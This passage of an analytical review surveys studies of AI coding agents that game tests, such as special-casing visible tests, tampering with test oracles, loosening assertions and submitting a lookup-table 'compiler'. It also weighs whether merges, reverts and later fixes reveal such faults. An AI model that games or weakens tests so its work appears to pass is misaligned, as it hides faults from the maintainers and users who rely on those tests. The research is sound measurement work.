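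The study covers eight settings, five of them unrelated to coding. All the models took advantage of flawed instructions or scoring in most of these settings. Grok 4 did so most often, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4 least often. Easy programming problems were among the settings with the highest rates, so models fit tests even when the real problem isn't too hard for them. In four pairs of open models, the version with more reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks gamed the coding settings more, with an average relative increase of 301%. Most of the models tested are from 2025, so the ranking may be out of date.

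*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) examined larger programs, giving agents 30 tasks that ranged from a parser for JSON (a common data format) to an operating system kernel. The agents could see tests of individual features, but not the hidden tests that combined them. For a database, for example, visible tests checked joining tables and grouping rows separately, and a hidden test did both in one query.

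Agents passed nearly all the visible tests but often failed many of the hidden ones. With Claude Code, the pass rate was 43 to 48 percentage points lower on the hidden tests. The gap was larger for weaker models and bigger programs. For each tenfold increase in program size, the 90th percentile of the gap rose by about 27 points, though size explained only a modest part of the variation (R² = 0.21). In an extreme case, an agent submitted a 2,900-line "compiler" that looked up memorised test inputs in a table.

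Zhao and colleagues treat the whole gap as reward hacking, which seems too broad. An agent may build joins and grouping in good faith but make a mistake in how they work together. It would then get the same score as an agent that had memorised answers for both.

Yao and colleagues audited runs by newer models, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. An auditing agent reads the task and a patch that passed, then writes a test for a requirement the patch may violate. The test counts only if the benchmark's reference solution passes it and the patch fails it. A second agent then checks that the task required the behaviour.

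| Benchmark | Runs that passed | Runs with a confirmed violation |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 805 | 61 (7.6%) |
| SkillsBench | 55 | 10 (18.2%) |
| SWE-bench Pro | 751 | 219 (29.2%) |
| DeepSWE | 2,848 | 1,240 (43.5%) |
| SWE-Marathon | 28 | 15 (53.6%) |
| All five | 4,487 | 1,545 (34.4%) |

The overall rate of 34.4% mostly reflects DeepSWE, which supplied four-fifths of the violations, and the highest rate comes from only two tasks. The figure combines overlooked cases, like the reversed list, with cases that look deliberate, like the shortened snapshot. It also depends on what counts as a requirement. On three of the benchmarks, a version of the audit that reused tests across runs rejected 1,863 runs instead of 1,265. Yao and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to unclear task descriptions.

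The 7.6% for SWE-bench Verified is far below the rejection rate in METR's experiment, where maintainers rejected more than 60% of passing patches before adjustment. If METR's patches contained about as many provable faults, most of the rejections must have had other reasons, such as code quality. But the 7.6% comes from GPT-5.6 alone, which is newer than any model in METR's study. The audit also can't detect a fault that the reference solution shares.

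The Qwen Team's *The Verification Horizon* (2026) reports that, during model training, an automated review flagged 30.00% of Qwen-Turbo's attempts at software tasks for overfitting to visible tests and 3.69% for tampering with a test's oracle. Attempts flagged for overfitting succeeded 51.6% of the time, compared with 60.0% for all attempts, so they made up about 26% of the successful attempts.

Which of these two percentages to use depends on the question. *Countdown-Code* (2026) counts solutions that copy values from the visible tests or return hard-coded answers, which is close to the definition of special-cased code. It calculates the rate only among solutions that pass the visible tests. Otherwise, a model that fails every test would appear never to cheat, even though its failures are no evidence of whether it would.

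### Why these rates can't be multiplied by merge rates

Multiplying a benchmark rate of missed faults by a merge rate doesn't reliably estimate the share of agents' pull requests that merge with a fault the tests missed. Using the 34.4% from Yao and colleagues and the roughly 77% merge rate for closed pull requests in AIDev-pop gives about 26%, while using the lowest and highest benchmark rates gives anything from 6% to 41%. That range alone makes the estimate nearly useless, and a better laboratory rate wouldn't fix it.

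The 77% merge rate is an average over all closed pull requests. Applying it to faulty ones assumes that maintainers merge them as often as any others, which means a relative survival of 1. The calculation therefore assumes an answer to the question we are asking, which is whether reviewers catch special-cased code.

The laboratory rate also covers a different set of changes. Yao and colleagues include only runs that passed the benchmark's tests, whereas pull requests on GitHub include unfinished work and changes that fail CI. Developers who use Codex or Claude Code can discard a bad patch before they open a pull request.

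Agents on GitHub may also have less reason to fit their code to tests than agents in SpecBench, which repeatedly revise a program to pass a set of visible tests. A Python project may have no test that runs the new code, so the agent would have nothing to fit it to. But an instruction to make CI pass could create the same pressure as a benchmark, and the share of agents that receive such instructions is unknown.

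A more promising approach would be to run Yao and colleagues' audit on the patches that METR's maintainers reviewed. The audit needs a reference solution, which few pull requests on GitHub have but every SWE-bench issue does. Comparing the confirmed violations with the maintainers' decisions would show how many faulty patches they accepted. To measure special-cased code in particular, researchers would need new patches from agents that could see the tests, and maintainers who didn't know what kind of fault to look for.

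## Reverts and repairs after merging

In popular repositories, about 4.5% of merged agent pull requests receive a confirmed fix within 30 days, and they seem to need such fixes somewhat more often than people's do. This low rate is weak evidence about whether tests were weakened, because a loosened assertion causes no trouble until the behaviour it used to check breaks, and the eventual repair may never touch the test.

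### Reverts inside pull requests

A revert is a commit that undoes an earlier one. Oukay, Begoug and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Code Doesn’t Stick*, looked for reverts in 33,580 agent pull requests with 86,315 commits. They found at least one reverting commit in 2.66% of the pull requests, ranging from 0.7% for Codex to 7.6% for Copilot.

The 2.66% is the share of 33,580 pull requests that contain a reverting commit. Those pull requests are nearly all of AIDev-pop and include thousands that never merged. The figure is therefore not the share of merged pull requests that maintainers later undid, even though Oukay and colleagues describe the reverted changes as judged unsuitable after integration.

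A commit in a pull request can undo an earlier commit in the same pull request. Suppose Copilot loosens the invoice assertion, a reviewer objects, and Copilot reverts that commit before the merge. This pull request would count towards the 2.66% even though the review worked. A pull request can also be a repair that undoes a change merged earlier, in which case the faulty change came from a different pull request, possibly a person's.

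The differences between agents suggest that many of the reverts happened before merging. According to *Who Finishes the Job?*, the median merged pull request has four commits for Copilot and one for Codex, and a pull request with a single commit has no earlier commit of its own to undo. This evidence is indirect, and the published figures don't show how many of the reverts undid merged code, so the 2.66% isn't a failure rate for review. The failure rate could be higher, because the 2.66% leaves out any revert that a person made outside these pull requests.

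Oukay and colleagues also read 500 reverting commits to find out why developers undid the changes. The most common causes were unintended side effects and overengineering (22.33%), incorrect function (22.13%), poor code quality (17.71%) and problems with dependencies, the outside packages a program uses (12.47%). They conclude that agents struggle more with scope and context than with purely functional defects. The top two causes differ by about one commit, so I put little weight on their order. Weakened tests are not among these four causes, though a rater could have classified a weakened test as incorrect function.

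Khosravani and Mockus count reverted commits instead, and find that developers reverted 1.1% of Claude Code's commits and 1.6% of people's. This is closer to measuring reverts after merging, although some of these reverts may have come before a merge. The lower rate for Claude Code could mean that its commits are better, or that developers prefer to repair them with a new commit.

Maintainers are more likely to repair a weakened test with a new commit than by reverting the pull request. If a pull request adds discount codes and also loosens one assertion, a maintainer who notices will probably fix the assertion and keep the discount codes.

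### Fixes within 30 days

*Who Finishes the Job?* tracks pull requests after they are merged to look for repairs of any kind. It covers agent pull requests from AIDev in repositories with at least 500 stars and merged human pull requests from the same repositories.

A later pull request was a candidate fix if it merged in the same repository within 30 days, carried AIDev's bug-fix label, and changed at least one file that the first pull request had changed. Shared boilerplate files, such as changelogs, did not count because nearly every pull request edits them.

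Two people then labelled 50 candidate pairs, judging whether the later pull request fixed the specific change the earlier one had introduced. They agreed on 45 (kappa 0.77). Claude Opus 4.8 judged the remaining 4,716 pairs. A person later checked 60 fixes that the model had identified, 30 for agents' merges and 30 for people's, and confirmed 27 in each group.

The table gives the results for the 4,505 agent merges that the researchers could follow for the full 30 days. The last two columns show who opened the verified fixes. Other agents opened the fixes not counted in those columns.

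| Agent | Merged pull requests | With a verified fix | Fixes by the same agent | Fixes by a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 63 | 3.2% | 0% | 50.0% |
| Codex | 2,049 | 5.5% | 59.2% | 38.4% |
| Copilot | 721 | 3.5% | 95.0% | 5.0% |
| Cursor | 153 | 5.2% | 87.5% | 0% |
| Devin | 1,519 | 3.7% | 72.7% | 23.9% |
| All five | 4,505 | 4.5% | 69.6% | 27.4% |

Candidate fixes, meaning later bug fixes to the same file, followed 22.9% of the merges, about five times the share with a verified fix. Most candidate fixes therefore did not repair a fault in the agent's change, and counting them all would greatly overstate how often those changes needed repair.

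The study compares agents with people only over the period that both datasets cover, which ends on 28 June 2025. Verified fixes followed 74 of 2,012 agent merges (3.68%) and 95 of 4,063 human merges (2.34%). Within the same repositories, the odds of a fix were 1.62 times as high for agents as for people (95% confidence interval 1.10 to 2.39).

That interval allows anything from a slight difference to more than double the odds. The shorter period leaves only four merges by Cursor and no verified fix for Copilot, so the result mostly concerns Codex and Devin. The comparison also doesn't adjust for the size of the change, and a pull request that touches more files is more likely to share a file with a later fix.

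Half of the fixes that arrived within 30 days came in the first week, as one would expect if most of them repair faults that show up quickly, such as a crash or a broken page.

### Whether review prevents later fixes

*Who Finishes the Job?* reports that, across all repositories pooled together, merged agent pull requests that later needed a fix had received slightly less review than the others. But among pull requests in the same repository that changed a similar number of files, those with more review were more likely to need a fix. Pull requests with ten times as many review items had 2.4 times the odds of a later fix, and those with ten times as many commits had 6.1 times the odds.

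Difficult changes probably attract more comments, take more commits and still leave more to repair, which is a more plausible explanation than review causing the faults. But the pooled result can't show that review prevents faults, since careful projects may differ from careless ones in many other ways.

The same difficulty applies to *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (Xia and Miller, 2026), which tracked the lines added to 182 repositories between May 2025 and May 2026. Xia and Miller measured how soon later commits changed or removed agents' lines compared with people's. This maintenance burden was about 6% higher for each 10-percentage-point increase in the share of changes that a project merged without review, the strongest relationship among the project characteristics they tested. Weaker testing was also associated with a higher burden, but the association was not statistically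 significant.

This is some evidence that skipping review creates more work for a project later. But reviewers might not have caught these particular faults, and a later edit to a line may not be a repair.

### Who makes the repairs

*Who Finishes the Job?* found that 69.6% of the verified fixes to agents' merged pull requests were opened by the same agent, while 89.1% of the fixes to people's merged pull requests were opened by people. Excluding Codex, whose commits aren't marked as agent-written, agents wrote every commit in 76.4% of the fixing pull requests they opened.

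These figures show who wrote the repair but not who noticed the fault. For example, a maintainer may notice that Copilot's code leaves tax off invoices and assign the repair to Copilot, which then appears to have fixed its own work.

Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, seem to find the opposite. They followed 854,139 lines from 2,802 merged pull requests by agents and people, and found that people made 87.7% of the later commits that changed agents' lines. Even among follow-up pull requests within 30 days, agents made only 25.5% of those that changed Devin's code and 13.3% of those that changed the other agents' code. But the study counts every kind of change, including new features and formatting, so agents could still write most of the direct fixes to their own merges while people do most of the other work on that code.

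Some of the agents' later changes complete the original task. Rahman and colleagues read 20 commits in which Devin changed its own merged code, and 14 continued the work of the original pull request or a series it belonged to. Of 20 such commits by Copilot, 6 did. Both samples are small, and over half of the Copilot commits came from one repository.

### Tracing bugs to the changes that caused them

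Mazloomzadeh and colleagues work backwards from bug fixes, so they can find faults that surface after more than 30 days. They also compare how readily maintainers accept different kinds of work. A program sorted 9,428 agent pull requests from popular Python repositories into topics based on their descriptions, and the researchers combined those topics into 24 groups.

Maintainers merged most changes to CI workflows, build settings and dependencies, often more than 90% of them. They less often merged code that integrates language models, changes to how projects evaluate models, and edits to structured data templates. For those three topics, the merge rate was 60% or lower in at least part of the period.

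Testing was among the most common topics. The merge rate for testing work started high and fell sharply over the time each project used agents. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues suggest that maintainers become more careful as a project grows and test changes need more validation. However, the study doesn't separate new tests from edits to old ones, and the rate may have fallen because projects gave agents harder testing work later on.

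To compare bugs, the researchers selected 2,275 merged agent pull requests and the same number of human ones from the same repositories and periods. They searched for commits whose messages contain words such as "bug", "fail" or "fix", and then applied an algorithm called SZZ, which traces the lines changed by a bug fix to the earlier commit that last edited them and treats that commit as the source of the bug.

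In all four periods, the SZZ algorithm linked a smaller share of agents' pull requests than of people's to a later bug, but the difference was statistically significant only in the last period (p = 0.021), when it was tiny. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues conclude that agents introduce bugs about as often as people, or less often.

I think this is weak evidence that the rates are the same. When other researchers tested this implementation of SZZ, only 39% of the commits it identified had caused a bug, and it missed a third of the commits that had. If such errors affect agents and people equally, they make the two groups look more alike than they are. The keyword search adds more errors, since a commit that fixes a typo also contains the word "fix".

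Khosravani and Mockus use a rougher method and also find no sign of extra bugs. They looked at the last commit to a file before a person fixed a bug in it. Claude Code had written that commit a third as often as expected from its overall share of commits. The method is rough because the last commit to a file may not have caused the bug.

Xia and Miller's results are less favourable to agents. Later commits replaced agents' lines at about the same overall rate as people's, but commits that fix faults replaced agents' lines at a 46% higher rate. Rahman and colleagues approximated this design on their own data, and their result depended on how they classified the commits. The rate of corrective changes was 32% lower for agents' code when the labels were based mainly on keywords, and 37% higher when the labels came from language models. Neither difference was statistically significant.

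In one analysis that corrected for the classifiers' mistakes, about 24% of later changes fixed a defect, whether Devin, the other agents or people had written the code. This is a share of all later changes, so one group's code could still need more fixes per pull request than another's.

The figure of 1.62 from *Who Finishes the Job?* seems to me the best single estimate, because it is based on whether the later change repaired the specific earlier one. But it comes from only 169 merges with a verified fix, and I see little reason in the other studies to expect a large difference in either direction.

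### How long problems last

*Who Finishes the Job?* cites work by Liu and colleagues, who ran static analysis on code that agents had written. Static analysis searches source code for suspicious patterns without running it. Of the issues that agents had introduced, 22.7% were still present in the latest versions of the repositories.

The other 77.3% had disappeared, but some may have gone because a developer deleted or rewrote the surrounding code without recognising a problem. The issues still present vary in age, so 22.7% isn't the chance that a new issue will last for any particular period.

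Most lines that agents add remain unchanged for months. In an earlier analysis of their data, Rahman and colleagues found that later commits had changed 28.0% of agents' lines and 34.5% of people's lines by the end of 2025, at least five months after the merges. Code from Copilot accounts for most of the difference. They found no reliable difference between Devin and people within the same repositories, but the sample was too small to detect even a doubling of the rate.

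*Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) followed merged changes for 90 days and found that the agents differed more from each other than from people on several measures of quality and maintenance. Figures that pool all agents can therefore be misleading here, as they are for merge rates.

A line may go unchanged because it is correct or because nobody had a reason to look at it. This matters especially for tests, which developers can run for years without opening the file. If an agent loosens an assertion about an invoice's total to `assert invoice.total() is not None`, the line will look durable in a study that measures how long code goes unchanged. Static analysis is unlikely to catch the change because the new assertion is valid code.

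### Why later repairs miss weakened tests

None of these studies reports a separate rate of reverts or repairs for test files, and their methods would miss many repairs to tests. *Who Finishes the Job?* covers only pull requests that AIDev labels as bug fixes, so it would leave out one that restores the strict invoice assertion if AIDev labels it as testing work. When a commit changes only test files, Xia and Miller's classifier adds points towards a "test" category, which they treat as prevention rather than correction. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues' search would skip a commit called "Restore strict invoice assertion" because the message contains none of the usual words for a bug.

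Timing is a bigger problem. A broken build fails the next CI run and somebody has to deal with it, but a loosened assertion doesn't cause a failure. If the same pull request also drops the tax from the total, customers may notice within days, but if the production code is still correct, there may be no fault to notice for years.

Suppose that 1,000 merged pull requests each loosen an assertion over code that is still correct, and that the behaviour the assertion checked breaks in 5% of them each year. Only about four of the 1,000 would lead to a visible fault in the first 30 days, so the rate of early fixes would hardly change even if reviewers missed every loosened assertion.

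Tracing the fault may also lead investigators to someone else. The table shows whether each method would count the agent's pull request in several versions of the invoice example. The agent both drops the tax and loosens the assertion in the second and third rows, but only loosens the assertion in the last three.

| What happens after the merge | Count of reverted merges | Verified fix within 30 days | Tracing with SZZ |
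|---|---|---|---|
| The build breaks and a maintainer reverts the whole change | Yes | Only if the revert is a pull request labelled as a bug fix | Only if the message contains a bug-related word |
| A customer reports the missing tax after a week, and a bug-fix pull request restores it | No | Yes | Yes, through the production code |
| The customer's report comes after three months | No | No | Yes, through the production code |
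| Another developer drops the tax a year later | No | No | No, it points to the other developer |
| Someone restores `== 107` during routine test maintenance | No | No | Probably not |
| The production code stays correct | No | No | No |

Even when a method counts the agent's pull request, it may record only a production bug. A developer who restores the tax may leave the assertion loose, so the test would miss the same mistake next time.

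The fourth row is the hardest to study, because the developer who dropped the tax did cause the bug. No algorithm that follows changed production lines will connect the bug to the agent's test edit. Someone would have to ask why the invoice test had passed and then look through the test's history.

Researchers could look for this damage by saving the original version of each test in which a merged pull request weakened an assertion, then running it on later versions of the project. If the requirement hasn't changed, the first version that fails shows when a fault entered that the original test would have caught. Old tests will often stop working for harmless reasons, such as a renamed function, so people would have to check the failures by hand. A test that never fails would show only that the weakened assertion has done no harm so far.
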